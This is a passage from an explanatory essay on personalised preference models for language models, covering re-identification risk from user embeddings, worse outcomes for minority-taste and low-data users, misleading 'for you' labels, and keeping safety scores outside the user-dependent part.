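Randomising the embeddings lowered accuracy by 1.2 points but kept about three quarters of the gain from personalisation. It only partly protected people's identities, because the test still matched 29% of embeddings to the right person, compared with less than 0.1% for random guessing among 1,435 people. If an attacker could tell that several embeddings came from the same person, averaging them would cancel some of the noise and make identification easier.

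The risk could also be different for preference models. Knowing how generous a reviewer is helps predict their ratings, and Ding and colleagues attribute the value of user IDs mainly to correcting for differences in generosity. A detailed representation of taste might be more sensitive to noise than an estimate of generosity.

### Minority tastes and users with little data

One of the strongest arguments for personalisation is that it can protect people with unusual tastes. Dong and colleagues' comparison of methods included one such user, the simulated user in Personal-LLM who usually disagrees with the majority. The table compares this minority user with the other seven, assuming the reported averages weight all eight users equally.

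| Method | Minority user | Average of the other seven | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 35% | 80% | 45 |
| Learned user embedding | 57% | 92% | 35 |
| Separate model for each user | 71% | 88% | 17 |
| Network that reads past choices (GPO) | 81% | 81% | 0 |

The embedding improved on the population model by 22 points for the minority user and about 13 points for the others. Compared with separate models for each user, however, sharing information between users improved predictions for the majority but worsened them for the minority user, whose preferences differed most from theirs. It is unclear how general this pattern is, because there was only one such user, and that user was simulated.

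Regularisation can cause the same problem for people with little data. Suppose a person's taste on some dimension differs from the average by $d$, and they have made $n$ choices. If the penalty shrinks the estimate in the same way as a rater offset, the part of $d$ that the model misses, leaving noise aside, is

$$\frac{\lambda}{n+\lambda}\,d$$

With $\lambda = 5$, someone whose taste differs by 3 points needs 25 choices to bring this error down to 0.5, while someone whose taste differs by 0.5 starts with an error that small. Someone with unusual taste therefore has to provide more data, and reveal more about themselves, to get equally good predictions.

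Weaker regularisation can fit a new user's few choices too closely, making predictions worse than using no personal part at all. A sensible safeguard is to use the population model until a person's own choices improve predictions, and to report accuracy separately for minority users and users with little data. This prevents some harm, but people with unusual tastes still wait longest to benefit.

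### Claiming to know someone

A system may label an answer "for you" when it has learned only what most people like. This can happen because of posterior collapse, or because the per-user part adds nothing measurable, as in the largest test on real chatbot choices. It can also happen when the scorer is personal, as in the Amazon experiment, where the system trained on the scorer made less varied recommendations. Testing the scorer alone would not reveal the loss of variety.

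When a model has little information about someone, it may also fill the gaps with assumptions about a typical user. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) removed messages in which ChatGPT users explicitly stated their demographics, then asked a language model to infer each person's age, gender and country from the rest. The model misidentified half of the women as men, often mistook Nigerian and Pakistani users for American or British ones, and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. These inferences reduced the privacy of people who fit the model's assumptions and put others at risk of being treated according to a false identity.

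Some users in Jain and colleagues' study noticed such errors. Only 45% of participants said that Claude Sonnet 4 understood their political views at least somewhat accurately, compared with 71% for GPT 4.1 Mini. A confident claim of personalisation would have misled many of the participants who did not say a model understood their views.

Developers can test whether answers are really personalised by generating one with the person's embedding and another with the generic embedding, then asking the person which they prefer without saying which is which. If the answers are usually the same, or people don't prefer the personal one, the label "for you" is misleading. A misleading label also makes it harder for people to decide whether to share their data, because they may give up privacy for a benefit they don't receive.

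### Setting bounds

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue that people can legitimately disagree about language, conversational norms and values, and that personalisation could serve each of them better, but that users' preferences should not override every other consideration. In their three-tier framework, which they developed further in a 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, national or international rules set the outer limits, organisations can add their own restrictions, and users can personalise the system within those bounds.

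In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) similarly calls for learning personal preferences within universal safety constraints. Gârbacea also claims that personalisation improves service for people with minority preferences without making it worse for others, but the losses for some new users show that this is not guaranteed.

One way to build such bounds into a preference model is to keep safety judgements outside the part that depends on the user. Simply adding a shared safety score to a personal score is not enough, because a large personal score could outweigh it. Developers can prevent this by limiting the personal part $t_u$ to the range from $-c$ to $c$:

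$$r(x,y,u) = s(x,y) + \mathrm{clip}\big(t_u(x,y),\,-c,\,c\big)$$

The personal parts of two answers' scores can then differ by at most $2c$. If a safe answer's shared score $s$ is more than $2c$ above an unsafe answer's, no user embedding can reverse their order. With $c = 1$ and a lead of 3 points, the safe answer always stays at least 1 point ahead.

A limit this tight would also restrict harmless preferences, such as a strong dislike of long answers. Instead, a shared safety model could reject unsafe answers first, and the full personal score could then rank the rest. For factual questions, the personal part could similarly affect only the style of answers that a shared model classifies as correct.

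Both designs depend on the shared model. If it fails to detect a dangerous or false answer, the personal score can still favour that answer. Fine-tuning the shared model during personal training could also weaken its safety judgements, so developers need to freeze it or retest it afterwards. The experiments described here did not test either design with user embeddings.

What belongs in the shared part is also partly a political question. People disagree about which content is harmful, and a strict shared standard could suppress the minority views that personalisation is supposed to protect. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues propose tiers that set out who is responsible for these decisions, but people would still disagree about them.
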